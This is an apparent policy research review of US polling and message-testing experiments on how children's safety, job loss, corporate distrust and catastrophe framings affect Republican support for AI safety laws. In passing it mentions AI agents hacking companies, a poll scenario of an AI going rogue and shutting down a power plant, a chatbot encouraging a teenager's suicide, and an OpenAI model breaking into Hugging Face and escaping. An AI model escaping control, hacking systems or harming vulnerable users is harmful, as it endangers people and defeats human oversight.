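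| What the AI did | Would penalize the company |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Support for penalties was similar for the teenager's suicide and the two catastrophes, the power plant and the terrorist attack. The case in the bottom row also involves a young person, so respondents seem to have given more weight to how serious the harm was than to the victim's age. Support in the five Republican states tended to be higher than the national average, especially for the suicide and the two catastrophes.

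The near-equal figures are compatible with the Engagious dial tests, in which conservatives dismissed warnings of future disasters as speculation. Each scenario asked respondents to suppose that the harm had happened, and someone who finds a rogue AI system far-fetched can still say that its maker should pay for the damage. The answers are good evidence that voters would hold companies responsible for catastrophes as well as for harm to children, but they don't show that both stories would be equally good at getting voters to care about AI.

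Among registered voters with children at home, 39% worried about technology changing childhood and 38% about what AI means for their children's job prospects. More of these parents worried about their children's health (51%), safety from crime (50%) and quality of education (47%). The survey didn't offer chatbots as a separate worry, so it may understate concern about AI. Some of the 42% who chose mental health may also have had chatbots in mind.

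### The candidate experiment

Toscano and Stone's experiment tested six versions of a candidate, who could belong to either party and hold one of three positions on AI. Each version's score was the percentage of respondents who said the position made them more likely to vote for the candidate minus the percentage who said it made them less likely.

To compare places, Toscano and Stone grouped the 17 states where Trump's 2024 vote share was highest as "red", the 17 in the middle as "purple", and the remaining 16 and Washington, D.C., as "blue". The responses of Republican-aligned voters, who include some conservative nonvoters, were as follows:

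| Candidate's position | Republican-aligned voters nationally | Republican-aligned voters in red states |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies liable for harms to children | Favorable | Favorable |
| Limit state AI regulation | Roughly neutral | Very unfavorable to a Republican candidate |
| Speed up power permits for AI data centers | Roughly neutral | At most slightly unfavorable |

Liability for harms to children was the only position that helped candidates with Trump's supporters nationwide. The effect of supporting preemption of state laws varied by state. Republican candidates who supported it lost support in red states but not in purple ones, and Republican-aligned voters in blue states favored these candidates. This may be because Trump voters in Utah expect preemption to override laws written by Republicans, while those in California expect it to override laws written by Democrats.

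The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* goes further than its experiment supports when it states that such voters will oppose Republican candidates who push policies to accelerate AI. That fits their response to preemption, but the effect for faster power permits, which would also accelerate AI, was close to zero. Toscano and Stone also write that no pro-AI position wins votes for politicians, but their results for Republicans in blue states are an exception.

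They also conclude that red-state Trump voters would switch if they had to choose between a candidate who supports the AI industry and one who opposes it. But each respondent saw only one candidate, so nobody had to choose between a Democrat who would regulate AI and a Republican who would not. The 6,200 respondents were also split across six versions, three groups of states and two political camps, which leaves an average of about 170 people in each combination, too few to measure small differences. Even if people predict their own votes accurately, which is doubtful, the experiment is better at ranking the three positions than at estimating how many votes each would win or lose.

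The child-safety position also combined a policy (liability for AI companies) with a reason to support it (harm to children). Toscano and Stone didn't include a candidate who would make AI companies liable for harms in general, or for a cyberattack. So Republican-aligned voters may have responded to the mention of children, to making companies pay, or to both.

### From children's chatbots to the most capable models

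No published study has tested whether concern for children makes Republicans more willing to regulate the most capable AI models. Rules to protect children and rules for those models can cover different things. An age check or a ban on sexual conversations applies to consumer apps, including those built on small models. A pre-release test of a powerful model might check whether it can hack a power grid or help design a weapon, which has little to do with how it talks to teenagers.

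The closest evidence is a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans that the Institute for Family Studies commissioned on May 7, 2026, when the White House was considering government safety checks before companies release new models. *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 90% of Trump voters supported the proposal and 3% opposed it, compared with 79% and 5% of Harris voters. Democrats usually favor AI rules more than Republicans do, so the reversal suggests that naming the White House raised support among Trump voters, lowered it among Harris voters, or both.

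The next questions did not mention the White House. Among all voters, 88% wanted the government to evaluate AI systems for national security and 87% for their effect on children and families. Trump and Harris voters were equally supportive. Majorities also supported testing for each of 11 specific harms. The institute thinks the support for family testing may be more "organic", because experts mostly talk about national security and have given voters little reason to think of families.

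These results show that many voters want both kinds of tests, which is useful to someone designing a law that covers both. But we can't conclude that one kind of concern produces the other, because people who distrust AI may say yes to every test on a list. Only a randomized experiment could show whether a message about children raises Republican support for tests for hacking or weapons.

Lawsuits may connect harm to children with broader AI regulation more directly than tests do. Hawley and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). Parents whose child was harmed by a chatbot are sympathetic advocates for such a law, which would also cover AI systems that aren't made for children. The January liability scenarios suggest that voters would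 accept this wider coverage.

In Washington, however, child protection has also become part of proposals to limit state rules on AI developers. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, puts children first among its recommendations to Congress. It calls for parental controls, age checks and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, but warns against "open-ended liability", according to Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a conservative family group. Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework* reports that the framework would also bar states from regulating AI development.

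Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, proposed a similar division in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services, and older minors would get extra protections. States could enforce their own laws on children's safety, but Congress would take the lead on regulating how companies develop models. The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute (2025) likewise separated child-safety and transparency rules, which it was willing to accept, from state requirements it considered ideological. In 2026 Marsha Blackburn, whose amendment had removed the moratorium a year earlier, was negotiating with the White House over a package combining children's safety rules with preemption, according to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*.

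The National Parents Union, which advocates for families, opposed the KIDS Act, a House bill, because it believed the bill would weaken stronger state protections and shield technology companies from lawsuits. Its *NPU Poll* (2026), an Echelon Insights survey of 1,511 parents, found that eight in ten across party lines said Congress must pass meaningful child protections. The bill's supporters could cite the same result, since they also say they are protecting children.

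A narrower deal could separate the two issues completely. Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy consultant, told Broadband Breakfast in October 2026 that broad preemption was not politically viable but that preemption limited to safety testing could be. Such a law could let states keep their rules on children's chatbots but bar them from requiring tests of the most capable models. None of these polls asked Republican voters whether they would accept that trade.

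## Job loss and distrust of large companies

Advocates argue both that AI will take voters' jobs, or their children's, and that powerful companies will use AI to profit at voters' expense. Politicians often combine the two arguments, as Hawley did when he said AI works against the "working man", but a voter can accept either one alone. For example, a retired Republican with no job to lose may still resent a company that fires thousands of people while its share price climbs, and a programmer may fear for her job without blaming OpenAI.

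People's interests also conflict more over job loss than over harm to children. Almost nobody defends a chatbot that encourages suicide, but a business owner may be glad to replace staff with software.

### The October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 30–October 5, 2026, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 60% said the same of illegal immigration. Ipsos surveyed 4,506 adults online, including 3,526 registered voters, with a margin of error of two points. The table shows results from the Reuters report, which CNA published as *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. A dash marks a figure that Reuters did not report.

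| Answer | Registered voters | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a threat to American workers | 84% | – |
| Competition from foreign workers is a threat to American workers | 74% | – |
| Large corporations are a threat to American workers | 73% | – |
| Illegal immigration is a threat to American workers | 60% | – |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% | – |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | – | 61% |
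| The government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes | 57% | – |
| The Trump administration has not taken AI risks seriously enough, or at all | 57% | about a third |
| Limit the building of data centers | 56% | 43% |
| Congress has not taken AI risks seriously enough, or at all | 54% | – |

Republicans make up about a third of registered voters. Even if the 16% who did not call AI a threat were all Republicans, roughly half of the party's voters would still be among the 84% who did.

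The comparison with illegal immigration is less informative about Republicans, because Democrats probably account for most of the voters who don't see illegal immigration as a threat to workers. Republicans may worry about it as much as they worry about AI, or more. Respondents could call all four things a threat, so the 84% measures how many people see some danger but not how strongly they feel about it.

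More people worry about AI's effect on jobs than about losing control of AI. The share who thought AI could get out of control, 62%, was about the same as in August 2025, despite a year of news about AI agents hacking companies. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll a week later found a similar difference among Republicans. A majority saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, but only 24% saw a high risk of human extinction, The Pulse of NH reported. Republicans also doubt that new jobs will replace the old ones. Only 17% saw a big chance that AI would create many jobs, and 42% saw little or no chance.

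The 61% of Republicans who wanted stricter regulation may have had any of these dangers in mind, because the question did not specify a reason. About a third of Republicans said the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, so more than a quarter of Republicans must have wanted stricter rules without faulting the administration.

### Other people's jobs

Republicans worry much more about jobs in general than about their own jobs. In June 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked a probability sample of 4,531 adults, including 1,463 Republicans, how concerned they were about each.

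| Possible effect of AI | Republicans: concerned | Republicans: very concerned | Democrats: concerned | Democrats: very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminating jobs in some professions | 72% | 33% | 84% | 52% |
| Putting them or someone in their household out of work | 47% | 21% | 61% | 35% |

"Concerned" includes people who were very or somewhat concerned. The sample had enough Republicans that their margin of error was only 2.6 points, so the 25-point difference between the two concerns is not due to chance. Retired people may account for some of the difference, since they have no job to lose and may not live with anyone who works.

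Other polls found a similar difference among all voters. According to Fox News, 56% said in April that AI hurts job creation in the United States and 21% said it helps. Those who thought it hurts people's daily lives outnumbered those who thought it helps by only five points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that workers tended to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs overall, but more of them thought it would make their own work easier than harder.

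Even the personal worry may partly reflect a general dislike of AI. In March 2026, the Democratic-aligned firm Blue Rose Research surveyed 6,594 people and found that 52% were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the next year. When the question added "because of artificial intelligence", the share rose to 56%. Losing a job because of AI cannot be more likely than losing a job for any reason, so some respondents were probably reacting to the mention of AI.

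Broader worries were more common in the same survey, with 79% concerned that young people would find fewer job opportunities because of AI and 77% concerned that AI would eliminate entire industries faster than new ones could replace them. Fewer respondents therefore already agree with a message that begins "AI will take your job" than with one about jobs for the next generation, though the first message could still have a stronger effect on the people who believe it.

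Worry about jobs has grown slowly. In December 2025, 77% of registered voters were concerned that AI would take American workers' jobs, up nine points from June 2023, according to Napolitan News Service (2025). The share of Republicans who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs did not grow between 2024 and 2026, so Republicans may have contributed little to the recent part of that rise.

### Helping workers or winning the race

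A March survey by Blue Rose Research tested the jobs argument against the competition argument by asking which of two goals the government should prioritize. The first was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, by funding new jobs and basic benefits such as health care, even if that limits technology companies' profits. The second was to give those companies incentives to keep innovating so that America "outcompetes the rest of the world", even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Trump voters chose helping workers by 50% to 24%, and 26% were unsure.

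The table shows this result with four other forced choices from Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. The last two come from a December 2025 survey of 6,265 people and do not mention AI.

| First option | Second option | Trump voters: first | Trump voters: second | Harris voters: first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help workers who lose their jobs to AI | Help American companies outcompete the world | 50% | 24% | 67% |
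| Limit technology companies' profits from AI and make them pay for jobs it eliminates | Let them profit as much as the market allows | 46% | 30% | 64% |
| Pay for a worker program by taxing the companies that profit most from AI | Pay for it by taxing fortunes over $50 million | 50% | 20% | 47% |
| Things in America are rigged for the elite | Things are mostly fair | 41% | 47% | 88% |
| Control prices because big corporations raise them unfairly | Let corporations set prices | 44% | 31% | 68% |

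The 50% to 24% result is strong evidence against the claim that Republican voters put winning the AI race first. But the wording favored the workers' side. Few voters would mind a limit on technology companies' profits, whereas the second option openly sacrificed American jobs. It also referred to "the rest of the world" without naming China. A March question that did name China gave a similar result. 48% of Republicans said that letting companies develop AI with limited regulation was a bigger risk than strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead, and fewer said strict rules were the bigger risk (Napolitan News Service, 2026).

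Trump voters' distrust seems to be more about technology companies than about the economy. More of them said the country was mostly fair than said it was rigged, yet they preferred, by 16 points, making technology companies pay for lost jobs. A speech that begins by calling the economy rigged would therefore appeal to Harris voters but divide Trump voters, though many in both groups would agree with its complaint about AI companies.

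The word "inequality" may cause a similar problem, since most Republicans in the October ABC poll did not see a high risk that AI would increase inequality. But Fox News reported that in December 2025, more than four in ten Republicans expected AI to increase income inequality over the next five years, about the same share as among Democrats.

In June 2026, Ipsos polled American workers for the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group. Two thirds expected AI to make things worse for workers by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on them, and only 6% expected workers to be its main beneficiaries, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). In a survey of lower-wage workers, 64% disagreed that Silicon Valley cares about AI's impact on ordinary citizens, according to Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens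 their jobs* (2026). Both surveys covered workers of all parties.

### What the video experiments measured

Blue Rose Research also has experimental evidence that messages about AI and jobs can change how people intend to vote. It combined the results of experiments on more than 1,000 videos styled as social media posts, from January 2025 to March 2026. Populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

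One example begins by telling viewers that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It accuses large corporations of wanting to fire everyone and keep the profits, then offers an "American Stability Plan" with three guarantees:

1. Anyone who loses a job to AI gets a new one, with their income protected up to $250,000.
2. Their family gets health care without premiums.
3. They keep their home as long as they are willing to work.

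Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for the plan. The script says about its opponents, "They work for the bots. We work for you."

This is stronger evidence of persuasion than a rating, but it measures gains in support for Democrats. A Trump voter who stays Republican but decides to support safety tests after watching a video doesn't count as a success. The published comparison gives each video one score, so it doesn't show whether the gains came from Trump voters, swing voters or undecided Democrats.

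The videos could therefore work very well for a Democratic campaign but be useless or even harmful to a Republican senator trying to pass an AI safety bill. If the message wins votes by presenting Republicans as serving technology companies, the senator's colleagues have good reason to avoid it. A Republican could make the same complaint about companies without attacking the party, but the firm's results do not show how well that version would work.

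The example also contains nothing about testing AI models or keeping them under control. Viewers who agreed with all of it would want guaranteed jobs, health care and housing, but might have no view on whether an AI lab should check a new model before release.

### Would saving jobs make AI safer?

Fear of job loss most naturally supports policies about work, such as job guarantees, retraining, or taxes on companies that replace people with AI. It can also support collecting better information about layoffs. In November 2025, Hawley and Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department about job losses caused by AI. None of these policies would stop a company from releasing a model that can help design a virus.

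Safety tests would do little for an accountant who fears that AI will replace her. A model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still do her job. If tests make AI more reliable, employers may even trust it with more of her work.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, but only 61% said the government should regulate AI to ensure economic stability. Some people who fear job loss evidently don't see regulation as the answer. Concern and support for regulation were nearly equal on safety, with 67% saying AI would have consequences that people could not control and 68% wanting regulation to ensure public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Majorities in both parties supported both kinds of regulation, though the published summary does not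 give the size of the Republican majorities.

CBS News found that worry about AI taking jobs was especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. But these correlations don't show that a message about layoffs would make Republicans want AI tested for hacking or bioweapons risks.

Distrust of companies supports testing more directly than fear of unemployment does. A voter who thinks a company would sacrifice its workers for profit can easily believe it would also cut corners on safety. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. These figures are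 for all adults, and Republicans may be less worried.

Some polls ask about protecting jobs and regulating AI in the same question, which makes it hard to tell which one voters support. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters thought it at least important for the next presidential candidates to have a plan for both regulating AI and protecting jobs. A voter who cares only about jobs could easily give that answer, so an advocate of safety tests can't count all 81% as supporters.

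### The objection to larger government

Conservatives can reasonably object that the job-loss argument could lead to a much larger government. Guaranteed work and health care would require a lot of public money, and taxes on AI companies could discourage investment. The federal government would also have to decide which layoffs AI had caused and what each company owed. Blue Rose Research gives conservatives some reason to worry, since it uses AI as part of a case for bigger economic interventions.

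Many Republican voters share the principle behind this objection. In a summer 2026 poll reported in Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026), majorities of conservatives called reducing the size of the federal government important or essential to being a conservative. In the June survey, Ipsos (2026) found that 51% of Republicans agreed at least somewhat that governments should not interfere with private businesses building data centers. But only 16% said this described their views very or extremely well, and 51% of Republicans opposed a data center in their own community.

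Most Trump voters want the government to respond to job losses caused by AI. When Blue Rose Research asked how the government should protect Americans from these losses, 51% of them chose making sure that new jobs are available, 13% chose giving people money, and 22% said the government should not intervene. Only 8% of Harris voters opposed intervention. Trump voters seem much more comfortable with help that leads to work than with cash.

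The 51% may include people who don't want larger government. The question did not specify what the government would do or what it would cost, and a conservative could think the best way to create jobs is to cut taxes and let companies hire. The 50% support for taxing AI companies doesn't show that half of Trump voters want a new tax, because that question offered only two ways to pay for a program that was assumed to exist already.

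Republicans are less resistant to regulation than to government in general. Few of them told Annenberg that the government had done too much to regulate AI. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland research center CISSM, reports that majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation but still supported five proposed AI rules.

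Requiring safety tests by law also costs the government far less than a job guarantee, so a Republican who wants small government may accept it more readily. An advocate who uses the jobs argument for such a law would have to explain how testing a model helps someone who might lose their job to it.

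## Tests that set the frames against each other

Two separate polls may find strong support for a message about jobs and a message about children, but they can't show which would do more for an AI law, because they put different questions to different people. A fair comparison shows several arguments to the same respondents, or randomly assigns respondents to different arguments. The comparisons so far suggest that Republicans respond better to arguments about harm that has already happened than to predictions. They don't show whether a campaign should lead with jobs, children or security.

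### A ranking of 18 messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a survey by the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public over the dangers of AI. On October 20 and 21, 2025, the foundation asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The foundation and its partners wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. They recruited respondents through five online panels and weighted the sample by age, education, 2024 presidential vote and other characteristics.

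In this MaxDiff study, each respondent saw 15 screens of four messages chosen at random. Each of the 18 messages therefore appeared about 3.3 times per person on average, and about 3,500 times across the whole sample.

Someone who clicked at random would choose each message as best about a quarter of the times it appeared and as worst about another quarter, so its simple best-minus-worst score would be about zero. The scores of all 18 messages must also average about zero, because every screen produces exactly one best and one worst. If jobs messages score above zero, others must score below it, even if respondents liked all 18.

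| Theme | Result among all respondents | Groups that responded more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score | People 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | Also high, with the most consistent scores | Women; people 65 and over with adult children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | People aged 25–34 |
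| Mental health | More often worst than best | People aged 35–44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score | People aged 18–24, who still ranked it fourth of six |

One message, a short story in which an AI therapist made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, the theme averaged about zero. With only three messages per theme, a single badly written one can change the ranking. Existential risk might also have done better with different wording, though it came last or second to last in most groups. The scores for messages about children varied least, so that theme's result depends less on how well the foundation wrote any one message.

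Respondents, who came from all parties, were much more willing to act on job losses than on a widening gap between rich and poor, although speeches about AI often combine the two. Republicans probably share this pattern, since Trump voters in the Blue Rose surveys wanted AI companies to pay for lost jobs but were divided on whether the economy is rigged.

### Trump voters and weapons messages

The paper's main finding about the right is that messages about weapons of mass destruction "resonate primarily with Trump voters and the oldest cohorts", which it attributes to a "security-oriented worldview". It also reports that tangible risks, such as those to jobs and children, beat abstract or existential ones in every group, including Trump voters. The weapons finding doesn't by itself mean that Trump voters preferred weapons messages to those about jobs or children.

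In this test, the weapons version of the catastrophe frame did moderately well overall and better among Trump voters, while the extinction version came last. An advocate who reads only that "existential risk" failed might also drop the weapons version, which is the one Republicans like best.

Trump voters were a small part of the sample. At 2024 turnout, a sample that mirrored the population would include roughly 340 of them. That would be enough to show a clear preference for one theme over another, but not to tell which of two themes with similar scores they preferred.

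The study had no theme about China, so it can't show whether Trump voters would rank competition with China above weapons or jobs. People who respond to weapons messages also won't necessarily want slower development. Balara (2025) reported that in the December 2025 Fox News poll, voters 65 and over and Republicans were both relatively likely to choose speed over caution.

### Why last place may not mean failure

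*From Catastrophic to Concrete* concludes that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but the ranking doesn't establish that. If a jobs message would persuade ten people in a hundred to sign a petition and an extinction message would persuade eight, respondents could still rank extinction last on nearly every screen. A campaign with both messages would be wrong to drop the extinction one.

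Respondents also had to guess what would move them, and the foundation's focus groups give some reason to doubt those guesses. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This view may be especially common among Republicans, who tend to prefer individual responsibility to government programs, though the paper doesn't report the focus groups by party. If so, Republicans could rank jobs first in a survey and still rarely call Congress about them.

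Some evidence from outside the survey supports messages about children. The paper compares worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several well-publicized warnings about extinction and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered Adam Raine's suicide. The paper calls this evidence illustrative, because search patterns are volatile and don't predict lasting political action. The data also don't show how Republicans responded, and people may search for a law because they oppose it.

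*Extinction Risk Is Not the Right First Sentence*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, uses the study to argue against opening with extinction. It says that motivating stories need someone to rescue, and that a story in which everyone dies leaves listeners feeling powerless. This is a plausible reason for the low ranking, but the MaxDiff test didn't examine it. The essay also cites a Seismic finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes this concern as steady at around 60% in various polls. The essay's figure is therefore weak evidence that warnings have backfired.

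The MaxDiff fieldwork took place nine months before OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, when a message about loss of control had to rely on a prediction. In August 2026, Engagious dial-tested messages that used a real event, and conservatives responded to them much better. A repeat of the MaxDiff study could include the break-in as a seventh theme. Without that repeat, the low rank of extinction is poor evidence of how Republicans would rank the escaped model.

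A message that gets people to act may not lead them to ask for tests of the most capable models. The paper predicts that public anger over harms such as chatbot suicides will produce broader rules, including tests before release, independent audits and liability for companies. It compares this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. But it also says lawmakers could stop at parental controls or age limits. The MaxDiff question was about taking action in general, so it can't show which of these laws respondents had in mind.

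### Arguments for and against testing

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefs respondents on a proposal and has them rate arguments on both sides before asking whether they favor the proposal. According to CISSM, experts from each side check that the briefings are balanced and that the arguments are the strongest available. This method is closer to a real debate than a poll in which respondents hear only one appealing sentence.

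*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between July 30 and August 7, 2025. One proposal in the survey would require tests of new AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance coverage for a medical treatment. The tests would check whether a program obeys regulations, protects data and treats groups of people fairly. A program that failed could not go into general use.

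Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation. The table shows how many Republicans found each one convincing.

| Argument | Side | Convincing | Very convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies chasing profit cut corners on safety | For | 86% | 43% |
| AI errors have already done serious harm, such as false accusations of benefit fraud | For | 86% | 48% |
| Companies have used AI to harm customers on purpose, such as by rejecting health claims | For | 85% | 48% |
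| Government should prevent mass harm in advance, as it does with new drugs | For | 83% | 41% |
| Many AI programs are biased against minorities, women and older people | For | 77% | 34% |
| Federal bureaucrats would gain too much power and could insert their own bias | Against | 73% | 28% |
| Industry can test its products faster than government can | Against | 69% | 24% |
| Existing laws already hold companies liable | Against | 66% | 24% |
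| Companies have their own reasons not to harm customers | Against | 66% | 22% |
| Rules would slow innovation and raise prices | Against | 65% | 23% |

In the end, 84% of Republicans favored the tests, compared with 81% of Democrats. A majority of Republicans had also found each objection convincing. At least 59% must have found both the argument about cutting corners and the one about bureaucrats convincing, since the two shares add up to 159%. Respondents evidently call arguments convincing quite readily.

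The arguments differ more in the share who found them *very* convincing. That share was 48% for the two arguments about real cases, false accusations of fraud and rejected health claims, and 41% for the general argument that government should prevent harms "we can't yet anticipate". Both cases also involve ordinary people with little power against a company or an agency, so the gap may partly reflect resentment as well as the fact that the harm was real. Still, it is consistent with the dial tests.

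Bias was the weakest argument for the tests, just as inequality was among the weaker themes in the Seismic ranking. The strongest objection was about federal bureaucrats. For advocates speaking to Republicans, distrust of Washington is a bigger problem than the warning about innovation, which 65% found convincing, though the technology industry uses the innovation warning much more often. The proposal let an independent third party run the tests, which may have reassured some people who dislike bureaucrats.

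Some of the 84% of Republicans who favored the proposal found it no better than tolerable. Before giving a final answer, respondents rated it from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (very acceptable), with 5 labeled "just tolerable". Only 76% of Republicans rated it above 5.

The survey doesn't test all four frames. None of the ten arguments mentioned China, job loss or chatbots that harm children, and the proposal covered software for loans and hiring, not the most capable AI models. The opening briefing did include a warning that powerful AI could become uncontrollable, followed by the view of other experts that this was an overreaction. Republicans' approval of tests for hiring software is encouraging for supporters of other tests, but testing AI models for bioweapons knowledge might draw different objections.

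The survey's closest match to a test of catastrophe against the arms race was a question about a proposed treaty to ban weapons that choose to fire without a human decision. Supporters asked respondents to imagine thousands of drones firing on a major city, and 81% of Republicans found that argument convincing. Opponents said that AI weapons would be more accurate, and that countries or terrorists outside the treaty would gain an advantage, which 65% found convincing. After two more arguments, 75% of Republicans favored the treaty, nine points fewer than had favored the tests. Evidently, Republican voters can find a warning about rivals convincing and still support some limits on AI.

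Respondents didn't give an opinion on the proposals before reading the arguments, so the survey can't show how many changed their minds. Unlike most polls on AI, though, it can show that Republicans still support a rule after reading a serious case against it.

### The 2026 surveys dropped the arguments

The program asked about AI again in 2026, in a national survey of 2,509 adults in February and in surveys of 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts from late May to late June. It presented the results as evidence of common ground between the parties. But the state and district version was much shorter. The questionnaire for Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026) shows that respondents read a sentence or two about each proposal, with no arguments on either side, and chose "favor" or "oppose".

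The table compares Republican support in the 2025 survey with the 2026 results from the Program for Public Consultation (2026). The last column gives the lowest and highest figures among Republicans in the 39 states and districts. A dash means the question wasn't in the 2025 survey.

| Proposal | 2025, after arguments | 2026, national | 2026, battlegrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI that makes important decisions before use | 84% | 78% | 69–91% |
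| Let government audit such AI once it is in use | 82% | 73% | 59–80% |
| Label all publicly shared deepfakes | 83% | 89% | 80–93% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 83% | 85% | 76–90% |
| Seek a treaty against weapons that fire without a human command | 75% | 81% | 59–87% |
| Seek a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs | – | 78% | 63–85% |
| Create a federal agency for AI | – | 79% | 66–85% |

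If opposing arguments turned Republicans against AI rules, the 2025 column should be consistently lower. It is lower for deepfakes and the weapons treaty but higher for tests and audits. Some of the differences probably come from wording. The treaty described in the 2025 survey would have let a United Nations agency inspect American weapons systems, a detail missing from the battleground question. Opinions may also have changed between the surveys, and the results for single House districts are imprecise because some come from samples of only about 400 adults of all parties.

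The 79% support for a new federal agency is hard to reconcile with Republicans' dislike of bureaucracy. The question didn't mention cost or power, and the agency's first task would be to "monitor new AI programs and try to anticipate potential problems". In 2025 most Republicans had found a complaint about bureaucrats convincing when they heard it, and a campaign against the agency would keep repeating that complaint.

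Support for a treaty on large-scale AI also looks inflated, because the question included no alternative or objection. Republicans were much less supportive of international cooperation when Fox News offered acting alone as an option, and when the AI Policy Institute mentioned that China might not go along.

The choice of questions also made agreement between the parties likely. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) says it used proposals that had already won support from both parties in the program's earlier surveys, which included briefings and arguments. The 2026 results confirm that this support extends to places with close elections. But the proposals aren't a fair sample of possible AI laws, and the results can't show which argument produced the support.

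The older surveys contain one hint that Republican opinion depends on who would run the tests. In the program's 2024 survey, when Biden was president, 76% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats favored testing before use. In 2025, under Trump, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats did. Support among all adults barely moved, from 81% to 79%.

### A randomized test of extinction warnings

Some researchers and campaigners worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes. If it does, advocates would have a reason to leave catastrophe out of speeches about jobs or children. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a digital research program run by Zurich's universities.

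The experiments compared people who had seen different portrayals of AI's risks. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), warnings of catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. In a post quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Hoes wrote that participants consistently put current threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss ahead of extinction.

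These experiments are better evidence of persuasion than any ranking, because they measured a difference that the warnings caused. They also help interpret the Seismic result, since people can rank extinction last among messages and still become more worried after reading about it. Both studies found that current harms matter more to people, so a campaign loses little by starting with them and adding catastrophe later, as the Engagious script did.

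The finding covers participants as a whole, in two countries, and it measures concern rather than support for a law. A Republican who grows more afraid of AI could want safety tests, want America to develop advanced AI before China does, or decide that nobody can do anything. The experiments tested whether individuals lose interest in current harms. As the 2026 review notes, they leave open whether talk of extinction distracts institutions, which have limited money and attention. A legislature with time for only one AI bill might have to choose between extinction risk and current harms, even if voters care about both.

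*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides evidence on the next step, from fear to support for rules. It used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between invented sets of rules whose features vary at random. Respondents who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety over innovation by a much larger margin than those who didn't. So did people who expected AI to harm them personally. Even together, the two studies do not show that a frightening message leads to support for regulation, because this experiment randomized the rules but not respondents' fears. People who already distrust AI may have wanted strict rules for other reasons, and someone made slightly more worried by a warning may not come to share their views.

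### What an experiment on Republicans would need

None of these studies, including the randomized studies of single topics, randomly divided Republicans among all four frames and a control group and then compared their support for the same AI law. Zhang and Dafoe tested arms-race messages on the general public, Toscano and Stone varied candidates' positions instead of the arguments for them, and Blue Rose Research measured how videos affected support for Democrats. So none of this work directly tested which frame moves Republican voters most.

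Size is part of the reason. Suppose that half of the control group supports a safety-testing law and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a three-point rise. By the standard formula, each group needs about this many people:

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

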